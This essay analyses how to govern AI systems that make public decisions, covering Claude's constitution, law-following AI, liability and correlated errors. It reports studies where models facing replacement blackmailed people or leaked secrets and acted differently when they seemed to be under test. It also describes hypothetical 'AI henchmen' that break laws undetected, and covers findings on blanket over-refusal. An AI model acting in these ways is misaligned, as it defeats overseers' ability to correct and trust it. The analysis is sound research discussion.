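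But two models trained on similar data may misread the same certificate in the same way, so the second could add less protection than it appears to. Too many checks can also stall work. When Hall asked AI agents with different goals to govern themselves, their constitution grew from under 200 words to nearly 10,000 while they got almost nothing of substance done. Hall also worries that requiring human approval for every decision would cancel the benefits of speed, but he suggests that approval may be essential for larger steps, such as deploying a powerful new model or moving it into a new field.

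When a forum finds a serious fault, it needs to stop the system, restore an earlier version and reopen the affected cases. It could act much faster than it could against a person. Nobody owes a program the notice and chance to respond that protected Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve, so the forum could suspend it on suspicion and reinstate it a week later without wronging it. The forum would only need to consider the people waiting for decisions.

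Those people may be the reason it hesitates. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) recounts what happened after Anthropic refused to let the US military use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government banned Claude, but the military kept using it in the war with Iran, including to identify targets, because it was too deeply embedded in classified systems to remove. Claude was formally a tool for human commanders, not a governor, but a benefits agency could become just as dependent on its AI. A legislature that wants a usable off switch has to pay for trained staff and a manual backup procedure, and make the agency practise with them. Rollback also repairs only the software. The 118 families would still need their money, and some might already have lost their homes.

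### Claude's constitution and Hall's three tests

A developer might be able to get the same result by training a model on good principles, and Anthropic has gone furthest in this direction. In January 2026 it published a new model constitution of about 80 pages, *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues describe as "a detailed description of Anthropic's intentions for Claude's values and behavior". They wrote it mainly for Claude, and Anthropic uses it in training and gives it precedence over any other guidance for the model. They say it is likely to change in important ways, but Anthropic appears not to have revised it so far, since the version on its website in late November 2026 had the same opening.

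Publishing Claude's constitution helps outsiders hold Anthropic to account. *Claude's new constitution*, Anthropic's announcement of the document, argues that publication lets people see which of Claude's behaviours the company intended and which it did not. In the constitution, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine the ability of legitimate overseers to correct, retrain or shut it down, which would support any power to suspend an AI governor. Anthropic also promises to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the models it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases. It does so out of concern for the models' possible welfare, but replaying an AI governor's decisions would also require preserved weights.

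Claude's compliance is harder to test. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that clear rules "make violations easier to identify", yet they generally prefer to cultivate judgement because rules fail in unforeseen situations. Shany likewise finds that Claude's constitution consists mostly of broad standards (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). An auditor can easily check whether a system sent a notice on time, but would struggle to establish whether it acted wisely.

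Hall (2026), in *The Enlightened Absolutists*, objects that Anthropic's document is not a constitution at all. From the history of attempts to restrain rulers, Hall draws three tests:

- Power must be divided. The Greek historian Polybius attributed Rome's stability to consuls, a senate and popular assemblies that could each check the others.
- Limits must be self-enforcing, which means that powerful people lose by breaking them. English kings often broke the terms of their loans until the revolution of 1688. Afterwards they needed Parliament's consent to change taxes or loan terms, and Parliament both funded the state and could credibly threaten to remove them.
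- Rules must outlast individuals. Frederick the Great of Prussia believed in religious tolerance and a free press, but nothing bound his successors to do the same.

Hall argues that, by these tests, Claude's constitution is "enlightened absolutism, written down". Anthropic writes it, interprets it, enforces it and can rewrite it at will. Under the constitution, Claude is meant to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power, but Anthropic could retrain Claude to think otherwise.

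Anthropic never presented Claude's constitution as a limit on the company's own power. Askell and colleagues use "constitution" to mean what constitutes Claude, and compare the document to a trellis rather than a cage. They add that Anthropic has separate internal mechanisms to stop its own official channels from training or deploying Claude harmfully, and that it hopes to make these easier for outsiders to trust. This answers the complaint about the name, but it doesn't help a government that wants to know what would stop the developer from changing an AI governor's principles once the government depends on it.

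Recent events support Hall on this point. Klaassen and Schroeder report that Anthropic gave up a commitment to stop developing models with certain dangerous abilities even if that meant falling behind rivals. The company had presented this commitment as binding. A government also might not get the model the constitution describes, since the constitution covers only general-access models. An Anthropic spokesperson said that models for the US military "wouldn't necessarily be trained on the same constitution". In its dispute with the Pentagon, the company relied on terms in its contract.

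Another gap is how the constitution is amended. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi would like Anthropic to promise to consult the constitution's main author, Amanda Askell, and the latest Claude Opus model on every change, and to say publicly when it overrides either. Zvi also expects discussion of the constitution to spread through later models' training data, so future versions of Claude would detect any change. That would make secret changes harder, but Anthropic could still change the constitution openly.

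Suzanne Nossel notes in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution also gives users no appeals, remedies or independent review. Nossel sits on the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what people may post. She recommends a similar body for Anthropic, though she concedes that the Oversight Board's powers are "sharply limited".

Hall proposes an outside board of five to seven members whose only task would be to prevent AI from enabling a dictatorship by a company, a government or the AI itself. A contract would guarantee the board access to safety evaluations, deployment decisions and internal deliberations. The board could delay any deployment by 90 days for independent review, either by its own vote or after a petition from employees. To address the worry that a restrained company would lose to its rivals, Hall suggests that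 Anthropic could make its commitment conditional on OpenAI and Google DeepMind accepting the same one.

Hall calls this a modest first step, and it would meet his tests only in part. It divides power a little, since the company could no longer release a model immediately over the board's objection, though it could apparently do so after 90 days. Whether the limit lasts depends on who appoints and pays the board's members. Tech Policy Press's *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* recommends that such a body have secure funding, choose its own members and apply standards that the company cannot change at its convenience.

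Stanger doubts that a company can create its own overseer. Meta's Oversight Board had over $200 million in funding, yet in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg abandoned fact-checking and rewrote the platform's speech rules without consulting or warning it. Hall, who has advised Meta on oversight, cites the same board as a model because its authority comes from a contract. The 2025 episode supports Stanger's view, since the board's contract remained in place and Meta acted outside it.

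A legislature could do better because it doesn't need the agency's or the developer's consent. For the widow's pension, a statute could let the agency run the system but give the auditor the records and the tribunal the power to suspend it. The statute could also say that a refusal has no legal effect without a complete log entry and a proper notice, so an agency that hid its records couldn't close the case. Veterans' law already treats refusals with incomplete notices in much the same way. Fixed terms and a protected budget for the auditor would help the arrangement survive a change of minister. A later majority could still repeal the statute, unless the country put these rules in its constitution.

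### Constitutions written by the public

Dividing power among officials does not settle who should choose the principles an AI governor follows. In 2023, Anthropic and a research group called the Collective Intelligence Project asked the public. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reports that about 1,000 Americans, roughly representative of the adult population, voted on proposed rules for a chatbot or added their own. According to Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023), the organisers reduced the results to 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's existing set. The two sets overlapped by about half, and the public's version put more weight on impartiality and accessibility.

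In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang and colleagues (2024) then trained one model on each set. The model trained on the public's principles was less biased on nine social dimensions and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. So a company can train a model on principles from the public without making it less capable. But Anthropic set up the process, and nothing obliged it to use the results. Abiri observes that Anthropic's 2026 constitution never mentions the experiment. More recently, the company has held discussions with scholars and clergy from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. In *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026), it says it hopes these discussions "might inform" the constitution.

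In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) proposes turning such advice into law. Citizens would draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations, and developers would have to train every frontier model used in the country on it, or at least have strong incentives to do so. Special AI courts would interpret the principles, and a compliance system would ensure that developers followed them. This would satisfy Hall's demand for divided power much better than a company's own board. Abiri calls the proposal a thought experiment because it assumes that training on a constitution works as developers claim, and accepts that public principles don't make any particular decision easier to understand. The widow would know which values her country had chosen, but she would still need the log to find out why she was refused.

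In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to handle citizens' disagreement about the principles for a model that their country develops for itself, using Denmark as the example. They would mark each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. A contested provision would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's, with a note of who proposed it and why. If one group's view kept ending up as the minority text, auditors could see the pattern and ask whether someone had captured the process. An underdetermined provision would deliberately leave a question for later interpretation. When a public decision has high stakes and the relevant principle is contested, they think the system should often abstain and defer to a human.

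They also simulated attempts to sabotage the drafting. The constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as well-intentioned people held three-quarters of the seats in the deliberating body. That condition is hard to meet, because anyone who wanted to control a national AI system would try to fill those seats first.

Taiwan has gone further than a simulation, though on a narrower question. Stanger describes how its digital ministry used a text-message lottery in 2024 to recruit 447 representative citizens to discuss how online platforms should deal with deepfake investment scams. Within months the government had put their concerns into an anti-fraud law. Many participants initially wanted to force platforms to reveal how their algorithms worked, but once they had discussed the pros and cons, the share in favour dropped 27.5 points. Almost 90 percent of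 participants wanted platforms to have to detect AI-generated content and label it. Citizens who set the terms for an AI governor might likewise ask for less disclosure than its critics do if they thought another rule would protect them better.

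## The argument from missing restraints

Even if a constitution can demand more of an AI governor than of any person, supporters of the stricter standard still have to justify it. One justification is that an AI system may have none of the restraints that keep human officials within the law, such as the fear of prison, disgrace or years of litigation, or the belief that breaking the law is wrong. In that case, the argument goes, threatening to punish the system would be useless, so a government must build restraint into it before giving it power.

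O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for this in *Law-Following AI*. They consider AI agents that can do anything a human expert can do at a computer, and worry most about those that would replace government officials. They assume each agent is loyal, meaning it consistently follows the instructions of its principal (the person it works for) and acts for that person's benefit. They distinguish law-following AIs, which are loyal only within the limits of the law, from "AI henchmen", which will break the law whenever doing so serves their principals.

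An AI henchman would still obey the law most of the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare it to a drug smuggler who obeys the speed limit because a traffic stop could expose the cargo. The henchman would avoid crimes likely to get its principal into trouble and commit the ones it expected nobody to detect. It could also be a better accomplice than a person, since it would not testify against its principal in return for a lighter sentence, and its memory might be erasable.

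The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only because of the consequences of breaking it. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart contrasted this with an "internal point of view", from which people treat a rule as a reason to act. Engineers might train an AI to behave as if it held this internal point of view, though philosophers disagree about whether an AI could hold any point of view. According to *Superintelligence and Law* (2026), such an agent would comply even without sanctions. That matters because sanctions may fail. Owners may not want to build them in, a very capable agent may be impossible to disable, and its motives may be so unlike ours that threats do not deter it.

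A government that replaced its officials with AI henchmen would lose little restraint from the threat of damages, because that threat is already weak. American police officers, for example, pay almost nothing when they lose a civil rights case. The threat of prosecution probably matters more. The law professor Jack Goldsmith, whom O'Keefe and colleagues quote, calls it "a very powerful check on executive branch officials", although a president can weaken it by promising pardons. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that more than forty scholars met in Cambridge in August 2025, and that few of them disputed that liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters human officials. That claim is hard to fault, although people who attend a workshop on law-following AI may be inclined to agree with it.

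Conscience is less clearly a missing restraint, because developers already train models to behave as if they had one. Anthropic, for instance, wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize illegitimate power. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge that leading companies also instruct their models to obey the law, but they worry that nothing obliges a company to do this and that some customers would pay for a model that would break the law for them. They would rather base the limits on law than on a company's own values, because elected legislatures make laws and courts can settle disputes about what the laws mean.

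### Staff who can refuse

An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out the plan, and any of them may refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues regard this dependence on a varied and imperfectly loyal workforce as an important safeguard against tyranny. A leader whose government was staffed by obedient AI systems would no longer need to persuade people to take part.

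*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan 2025) describes a president in 2032 who is losing a re-election race and secretly orders a team of military AI agents to assassinate the opposing candidate. The scenario adapts a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Trump v. United States*, in which a president gives such an order to the Navy's SEAL Team Six. The paper points out that soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president could be prosecuted. A human soldier who obeyed could go to prison, but an AI agent trained for loyalty would be deterred only from disloyalty.

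They also give a less dramatic example, in which AI agents at the US tax authority single out the government's political opponents for audits and leave no record of the decision. An outside auditor might still detect this by rerunning the selection with only the taxpayers' political donations changed.

Staff refusal is also an unreliable check, since dictators have usually found enough people willing to obey. It works when a leader cannot tell who will refuse, or how many. AI agents would remove much of that uncertainty because a government might run thousands of copies of one model. A coup would be harder to stage than it is now if the model reliably refused unlawful orders, but if someone found a way to make it comply, every copy might do so. The model's design therefore matters much more than the character of any one soldier, which is perhaps the best reason to examine the model before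 it has any power.

### The AI warden

O'Keefe and colleagues use a prison example to show how replacing a person with an AI could also deprive a victim of the remedy available today. A state prisoner needs a daily dose of medicine for a month to avoid permanent damage to their eyesight. After the prisoner is rude to a guard, the warden decides to make an example of them and forges a note from the prison doctor telling the pharmacist to withhold the medicine. The prisoner tries to reach a lawyer, who could ask a court for an emergency order, but the lawyer cannot call back until the next day, when the prisoner's eyesight is already permanently damaged.

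Suppose first that the warden is human. The state has strong immunity under its own law, so the prisoner cannot sue it. But a federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue a state official who violates their constitutional rights. Qualified immunity would probably not protect the warden, because the Supreme Court established in 1976 that officials may not intentionally interfere with prescribed treatment. Despite its immunity, the state would probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

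Now suppose an AI warden runs the prison by sending orders to the staff, and it forges the same note. Section 1983 applies only to a "person", which the AI is not, so the AI owes no damages for the state to pay on its behalf. The pharmacist, who was deceived, is not liable either, and the state is still immune. The prisoner therefore gets no compensation for the same loss of eyesight.

The prisoner might sue the officials who installed the AI warden, which the example leaves out. To win, the prisoner would have to prove that those officials were themselves deliberately indifferent to the danger, which would be hard if the system had behaved well until then.

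The gap in the law here has little to do with fear. The prisoner gets nothing because of how one statute defines a defendant and because the state is immune. A legislature could fix this by letting victims sue the state for what its AI does, and O'Keefe and colleagues suggest something similar for the federal government. The AI warden's victim would then have roughly what the human warden's victim already has, so the standard would be equal rather than stricter. But money would not restore the prisoner's sight, so a warden that would not forge the note would be better than a right to sue.

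### Duties without rights and proof before use

Requiring an AI to follow the law is difficult because laws impose duties on persons. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* (O'Keefe, 2025) compares telling an AI to follow the law today with telling a cow to do so, since no law applies to either. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore propose making AI agents "legal actors", which would have legal duties but not necessarily rights. They reason that nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but it would be reasonable to require a knife to retract its blade if it were able to, and could perceive that someone was about to commit murder with it.

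Many crimes also require a state of mind, such as intent. Courts could infer one from an AI's instructions and behaviour, much as they do for companies, or lawmakers could write versions of these crimes for AI that don't require one. Under such a version, an AI would break the law against deceptive selling by making a false statement, whether or not it knew the statement was false.

The law already has bodies somewhat like this. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) points to Spanish investment funds and British unit trusts, which are not legal persons but hold their own assets and are responsible for their own obligations. Both need a regulator's permission to operate and can lose it. An AI agent could likewise have money set aside to pay its fines and damages. But if victims could claim only from that money, the agency and the developer could limit their losses by keeping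 the amount small, which is close to the "shell company" that Bryson warned about. O'Keefe and colleagues intend the AI's duties to add to those of developers and users, who would therefore have to remain liable once the AI's money ran out.

It may also be hard to keep holding an AI to duties without giving it rights. Slavery is the historical precedent for duties without rights. O'Keefe and colleagues reject it as a model but leave open whether an AI might one day have interests that deserve protection. Some people at the Cambridge workshop argued that a court could not fairly decide whether an AI had broken the law without giving it some rights, such as a lawyer and an appeal, and the workshop's proceedings accept this argument. An AI governor would then have some of the procedural protections that a human official has. A legislature could limit these protections to trials over past conduct,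 so that a forum could still suspend the system at once.

The proposal's strictest demand is that an agency show that an AI agent follows the law before using it in a sensitive role. The agent would have to reach a minimum score on a set evaluation. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress could make this a condition of funding. They feel strongly about it only for the government's most coercive powers, such as surveillance, prosecution and imprisonment, and would leave agencies freer to use AI for tasks such as writing leaflets about national parks. Courts could enforce the requirement by setting aside any order from an AI agent that had not been shown to follow the law.

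O'Keefe and colleagues say the most significant objection to such tests may be that they would weaken the government by slowing its adoption of AI. They expect good design can prevent this, but have not yet shown how. They are also sceptical of banning AI from government altogether, partly because officials may need trustworthy AI to supervise the AI that companies use.

### Immunity for a system that feels no fear

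If the Supreme Court gives officials immunity from lawsuits mainly to keep them from becoming timid, then an AI system that cannot be frightened has no claim to that immunity.

But whoever has to pay the damages may become timid. Suppose a state uses an AI to decide which prisoners to release on parole, and victims can sue whenever a released prisoner attacks them. If the developer had to pay, it would have good reason to adjust the system to keep more people in prison. Few of those wrongly kept there could prove that they would have behaved well. The system would then decide every case as a frightened official would, even though it felt no fear.

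Lawmakers faced a similar problem when officials were personally liable for their mistakes. The Liberty Fund (2020) published an essay on how the United States once offset the risk of lax enforcement by paying tax collectors and customs agents on commission. According to the essay, a lack of evidence makes it hard to judge how well this worked, though one historical account suggests it worked quite well. A government could likewise pay an AI's developer for accuracy and penalise both wrongful detentions and wrongful releases. It would need a way to find both kinds of error. Replay could only partly provide this, because nobody can observe how a prisoner who stayed inside would have behaved if released.

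The payer may also hardly react. Cities that pay for police misconduct often do little to prevent more of it, and sceptics at the workshop observed that insurance against cyberattacks does not seem to have made companies much more secure. If agencies treated damages for an AI's mistakes as a routine expense, lifting immunity would make them neither timid nor careful. Compensating the victims would still be enough reason to lift it.

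Some kinds of immunity have purposes besides preventing timidity. *Immunity, Politics, and the Rule of Law* (2022) observes that judges would find it hard to decide cases if they faced constant lawsuits. An AI judge would lose no time to lawsuits, but the court's staff would, and losing parties could use them to reopen finished cases. An AI's lack of fear therefore removes the argument for protecting the AI itself but leaves some reason to protect the institution around it. A legislature could let victims sue the agency directly, much as Germans sue the state for an official's wrongs, and could send complaints about an AI judge's rulings to an appeal court.

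### Unclear law, unjust law and superficial obedience

A law-following AI has to decide what the law requires, and lawyers often disagree about that. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that it might predict how a court would rule, as long as it ignores improper influences, such as the chance that a judge would take a bribe. This method would not help with the many rules that bind the executive but never come before a court.

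A serious weakness in the case against tyranny is that someone must decide what the law requires of AI agents. American presidents can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through lawyers at the Department of Justice. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, a president could get an unlawful order carried out by having a lawyer call it lawful. If the agents could reject them, Congress would arguably have taken away part of the president's authority. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan think there are good arguments that letting agents refuse is constitutional, but they do not consider the matter settled. Giving the courts the last word would also concentrate power, since one judge's ruling could change the behaviour of every agent in the government. O'Keefe and colleagues would send such disputes to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

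Other legal systems may need different answers. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a survey of the field, criticises this literature for relying on the common law of principals and agents while neglecting civil, religious and customary law.

A clear law can also be wrong. A law-following AI would refuse an illegal order to jail the opposition, but it might carry out the same order once a compliant parliament had made it legal, while a human official might still refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that many immoral acts are legal, and they don't want law to be the only limit on AI. But builders who add moral limits have to decide whose morality to use, which is the problem that following the law was supposed to avoid.

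Current models may have trouble telling good rules from bad ones. *Blind Refusal*, a post on Philosophy of Computing, discusses a study of how AI models respond when people ask for help getting round a rule. Most models tended to refuse whether or not the rule deserved obedience. xAI's Grok helped much more often, but it was also much more willing to help people evade good rules. *Blind Refusal* concludes that models need more than "fastidious rule-following".

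Even good laws can do harm if a machine applies them without exception. The workshop's proceedings note that people resent perfect enforcement even of traffic laws they support, and that automated monitoring could enforce privacy rules more aggressively than legislators ever expected. In war, a weapon programmed too cautiously might not fire on a lawful target, leaving allied soldiers exposed.

O'Keefe and colleagues reply that an AI need not obey every law perfectly. They would start with the most important laws, such as the constitution and the core of criminal law, and might let an agent take some legal risks. This answers most of the worry about discretion, since a warden loses no useful flexibility by being unable to forge a doctor's note. But starting with core laws also limits what the proposal can do for ordinary claimants. Those laws might not include a widow's right to a full explanation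 of why she lost her pension, although her case is much more typical of government than a coup is.

Hernandez Delgado thinks the legal part of the proposal is workable but doubts that anyone can make an AI follow the law reliably. An AI might learn to appear law-abiding during tests and behave differently afterwards, which she calls "performative compliance". She cites experiments in which Anthropic researchers placed 16 leading models of the time in simulated companies. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, they sometimes blackmailed people or leaked secrets, and telling them not to only partly reduced this behavior. In another study she cites, 5 of 25 models responded to harmful requests differently depending on whether they appeared to be under evaluation or in use.

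These experiments were done in 2025 on models that developers have since replaced, and the scenarios were deliberately extreme. Hernandez Delgado also reports a more encouraging test, in which researchers gave eight models 322 prompts asking for help violating the laws of war. Most of the models refused more than 90 percent of the prompts, but the violations were obvious, and real requests would often be better disguised.

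She also questions what it would mean for an AI to succeed. An AI trained on the letter of the law may look for loopholes, while one trained on its spirit has to judge the purpose of each rule, which brings back the disagreements about values. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an advanced AI will respect any limits. Much therefore depends on how well tests can reveal an AI's real tendencies, though even imperfect tests would catch some AI henchmen. Hernandez Delgado would repeat the tests after every major change, monitor the AI in use and keep the power to withdraw its permission. She notes that the law treats people similarly, since most are expected to obey but there are still provisions for those who do not.

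### A stricter standard or another route to the same one

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan end their article by asking AI to comply with "the same standards we expect of human officials". In the longer paper, O'Keefe and colleagues want the law to require obedience from AI agents "at least as rigorously" as from humans. Both pieces are therefore close to the one-standard view on the content of the rules. The same rule would forbid an AI warden and a human warden from interfering with the prisoner's medicine.

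Human officials must meet some conditions before taking the job. They take oaths, and the FBI and the armed forces generally reject people with felony convictions. But a candidate with a clean record does not have to prove what they would do if a president ordered a murder, while an AI agent would have to provide evidence of what it would do. Requiring this evidence before granting power makes the standard stricter for AI in this respect, even though the proposal is meant to make AI officials as law-abiding as human ones.

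That aim also limits how strict the requirement can fairly be. Testing should make up for the restraints an AI lacks, and how much those restraints matter depends on the job. They matter a great deal for a soldier or a prison warden, who can do terrible things on someone else's orders. They matter much less for a program like the US Department of Veterans Affairs' pension system, which can only grant claims under fixed rules. If an AI official proved over many years to be as law-abiding as the people it replaced, the argument would no longer justify treating it more strictly, at least until someone retrained it.

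The argument also does not justify allowing AI governors fewer honest mistakes than human governors, so that stricter limit would need another reason. Fear and conscience may make a clerk more careful, but even a clerk with plenty of both can misread a death certificate.

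## The arguments from unfamiliar errors, scale and privacy

Honest mistakes could still justify a stricter standard if an AI governor's mistakes were harder to foresee than a clerk's, or if each one harmed many more people. A separate argument for stricter disclosure is that a forum can examine a machine more closely than it can examine a person, because the machine has no privacy to invade.

### Errors nobody thinks to look for

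Supervisors know that clerks get tired, skip pages, hurry to clear a backlog and favour people like themselves, and agencies have built their checks around these habits. A system that learns from data can make errors that these checks don't cover. One program trained to detect pneumonia in lung scans worked well in the hospital that supplied its data but not elsewhere. It had learned to spot the word "PORTABLE", which a mobile scanner stamped on its images, because patients scanned on the way to hospital were more likely to have pneumonia. A supervisor used to checking human radiologists would have no reason to look for this error.

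Hill (2024), in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, turns this difference into an argument, in reply to philosophers who see no reason to demand more transparency from AI than from people. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody can fully inspect how a person or a learned AI system reaches a decision.
2. How dangerous a hidden process is depends on how stable, uniform and safe it is.
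3. Human thinking evolved slowly, in similar environments, and varies fairly little from person to person. AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and have different goals.
4. Equal transparency therefore leaves more risk with AI, so AI should meet a higher standard of transparency.

Hill's extreme case is the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips because it found a strange way of fulfilling its instructions. No human official would choose that, however little we know about the official's mind. Hill makes the same point about discrimination, arguing that people will go on being racist in predictable ways, but an AI could develop new forms of racism and new ways of hiding them. An auditor who reruns pension claims with the surnames changed may catch ordinary prejudice, but would probably not think to check whether the system had learned to treat forms scanned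 at public libraries as less reliable.

"Safe" is too generous a word for human decision-making, because officials have organised many massacres from familiar motives. But Hill only needs human decision-making to be safer than AI decision-making, and a society can at least prepare for motives it knows. The conclusion concerns only transparency, so it doesn't make a general case for strictness. If nobody can yet read a system's hidden reasoning, trials and a limited mandate may reduce the same risk more reliably than demanding transparency.

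Hill accepts that there might be no relevant difference between opaque AI and people if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and it had proved as predictable over a long period. The stricter standard is therefore provisional, and an AI governor could in principle meet the conditions for ending it.

An AI pension system may need a long probation even if it decides more claims in a month than a clerk does in a career. A million claims from a calm year are weak evidence of how well it will handle a new law, or a pandemic that changes what doctors write on death certificates. A clean record also means little unless someone has searched carefully for errors. The VA's pension program ran for years with uncorrected defects, so an absence of scandal would have been little evidence that it was working well.

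Updates make a model's track record harder to interpret. A clerk keeps mostly the same habits after a training course, but retraining a model can change its behaviour even on cases unrelated to the retraining. An agency that restarts the probation after every update may never finish it, but refusing updates to protect the record leaves known faults uncorrected.

One compromise is to replay old claims through the new version. Suppose it decides 100,000 of them and differs from its predecessor on 60. Staff can read those 60 files, and the predecessor's record remains fairly good evidence of how the new version will handle similar claims. It is much weaker evidence for claims unlike any in the archive, where unfamiliar errors are most likely.

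Hill treats uniformity as an advantage of human decision-makers, because what supervisors learn about one person helps them supervise the next. By that measure, a government that used one unchanging model everywhere might eventually do better than a government with a thousand clerks. But any fault in that model would affect everyone the government served.

### One fault in every office

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the law professor Deborah Hellman call a system that decides cases across a whole sector an "algorithmic leviathan". They concede that an employer who rejects an applicant for not wearing purple shoelaces is being foolish but has not necessarily wronged the applicant, since employers have no general duty to choose staff efficiently. The situation changes, they argue, if every employer uses the same program and it has picked up that preference from its training data.

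Creel and Hellman argue that shutting someone out of an important part of life requires a strong justification, and that a flawed system used everywhere shuts out the same people everywhere. They conclude that anyone who makes such a system dominant owes a justification that a single employer would not. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023), Creel and Hellman consider this exclusion unfair even if the system is highly accurate overall.

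Unlike a job applicant, a widow claiming her pension has a legal right to it, so even one incorrect refusal wrongs her. She never had a second pension office to try, so the danger is that the same model also handles her housing and tax claims, or decides her appeal, and misreads her husband's records every time. Agencies do share systems; Jain and colleagues report that 8 of the 10 largest US federal agencies used the same service to screen job applicants' résumés.

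Replacing many offices with a single AI system can make a very large error more likely, even if the average number of people wronged stays the same. Suppose 1,000 offices each serve 1,000 people, and each office has an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a new rule and wronging everyone it serves. On average, 10 offices misread the rule and wrong 10,000 people. Now suppose one AI system serves all million people and has the same 1 percent chance of misreading the rule. The average is still 10,000, but there is a 99 percent chance that the system wrongs no one and a 1 percent chance that it wrongs all million.

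| | 1,000 independent offices | One system |
|---|---|---|
| Average number wronged | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance that nobody is wronged | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 percent |
| Chance that everyone is wronged | Practically zero | 1 percent |
| Standard deviation | About 3,100 people | About 99,500 people |

Someone who cared only about the average would have no preference, and someone who wanted the best chance of a year without injustice would choose the single system. The argument against the single system is that harm gets harder to repair as it grows. Tribunals, charities and emergency funds might cope with 10,000 wronged families, but a million at once would overwhelm them.

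This argument supports stricter treatment of faults that affect every similar case, but not a stricter limit on every kind of error. A system that independently misreads 1 percent of files also wrongs about 10,000 people in a million, with almost no chance of wronging everyone.

It also depends on the offices being independent, which real offices are not. Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that people make correlated errors because they share a culture, biases and sources of information. Hiring managers, for example, tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate people with foreign accents. Pension offices also share a manual, so one badly written paragraph can mislead all of them.

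If *N* decision-makers are equally likely to err, and the correlation between any two decision-makers' errors is ρ, they spread risk only as well as *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, the thousand offices are equivalent to about ten independent ones. The standard deviation rises from 3,100 people to about 31,600, which is still a third of the single system's.

A government that used several AI systems to restore independence would gain very little if they were copies of one model. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of the same model had the forecasting power of about 1.4 independent forecasters. A simulated market of ten honest copies was right 67.6 percent of the time, compared with 70.2 percent for one copy alone.

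Buying models from different companies protects against shared errors less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when their developers and designs differed. Switching to better models may therefore reduce the number of errors without making the remaining errors more independent.

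Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the 0.3 percent expected if each firm had chosen applicants at random. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, so the 20 percent does not measure injustice.

Other correlation figures need similar care. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, but a surprising event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, 2026) shows that the amount of excess agreement depends on the baseline for independence and on the choice of models and questions. The evidence is stronger for the claim that different models share many errors than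 for any particular figure.

Hedden and Raghavan think the fear of exclusion is mistaken, at least in hiring. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten end up without a job whether the firms use one program or ninety. They acknowledge that a variety of programs would get more people hired if every firm took anyone above a fixed score, but reply that this assumes extra jobs. Pensions have no such limit, since everyone who meets the conditions should get one, so their reply does not apply to a benefits system. They leave medicine and criminal justice to future research.

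Their point about correction is better. Discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when one algorithm determines the outcomes than when many algorithms interact to produce them. In the pension example, auditors would have to replay one system and repair one fault, whereas ten mistaken offices would need ten investigations, and the complaints at each office might look routine.

However, variety can also expose mistakes. When 990 offices grant a type of claim and ten refuse it, a lawyer who deals with several offices may notice. If one system refuses everybody, the refusals may look like the correct reading of the law. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the system's decisions with an independent reading of the rule, and somebody then has to act on what the comparison shows.

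If auditors check a sample and stop a faulty system after its first 10,000 cases, the most people it could wrong falls from a million to 10,000, and the average falls from 10,000 to 100. To match that average in the thousand offices, auditors would have to catch each mistaken office after about ten cases. A legislature could therefore require an agency to introduce a system in stages, with people checking a sample of decisions before each expansion.

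Creel and Hellman propose instead choosing at random among several equally good programs for each decision, so that nobody is rejected everywhere. This suits hiring, where several applicants may deserve the job, but it suits pensions badly, because two widows with identical files should get the same answer. For pensions, a second model that checks the first would work better, although the two might make the same errors.

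Someone also has to monitor the government as a whole, since each agency sees only its own results. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that when many decision-makers adopt one algorithm, the overall quality of their decisions can fall even if the algorithm is more accurate for each of them alone. The paper models choices such as hiring, but a legislature could reasonably worry that agencies would each buy the system that looked best and end up all depending on the same one without intending to.

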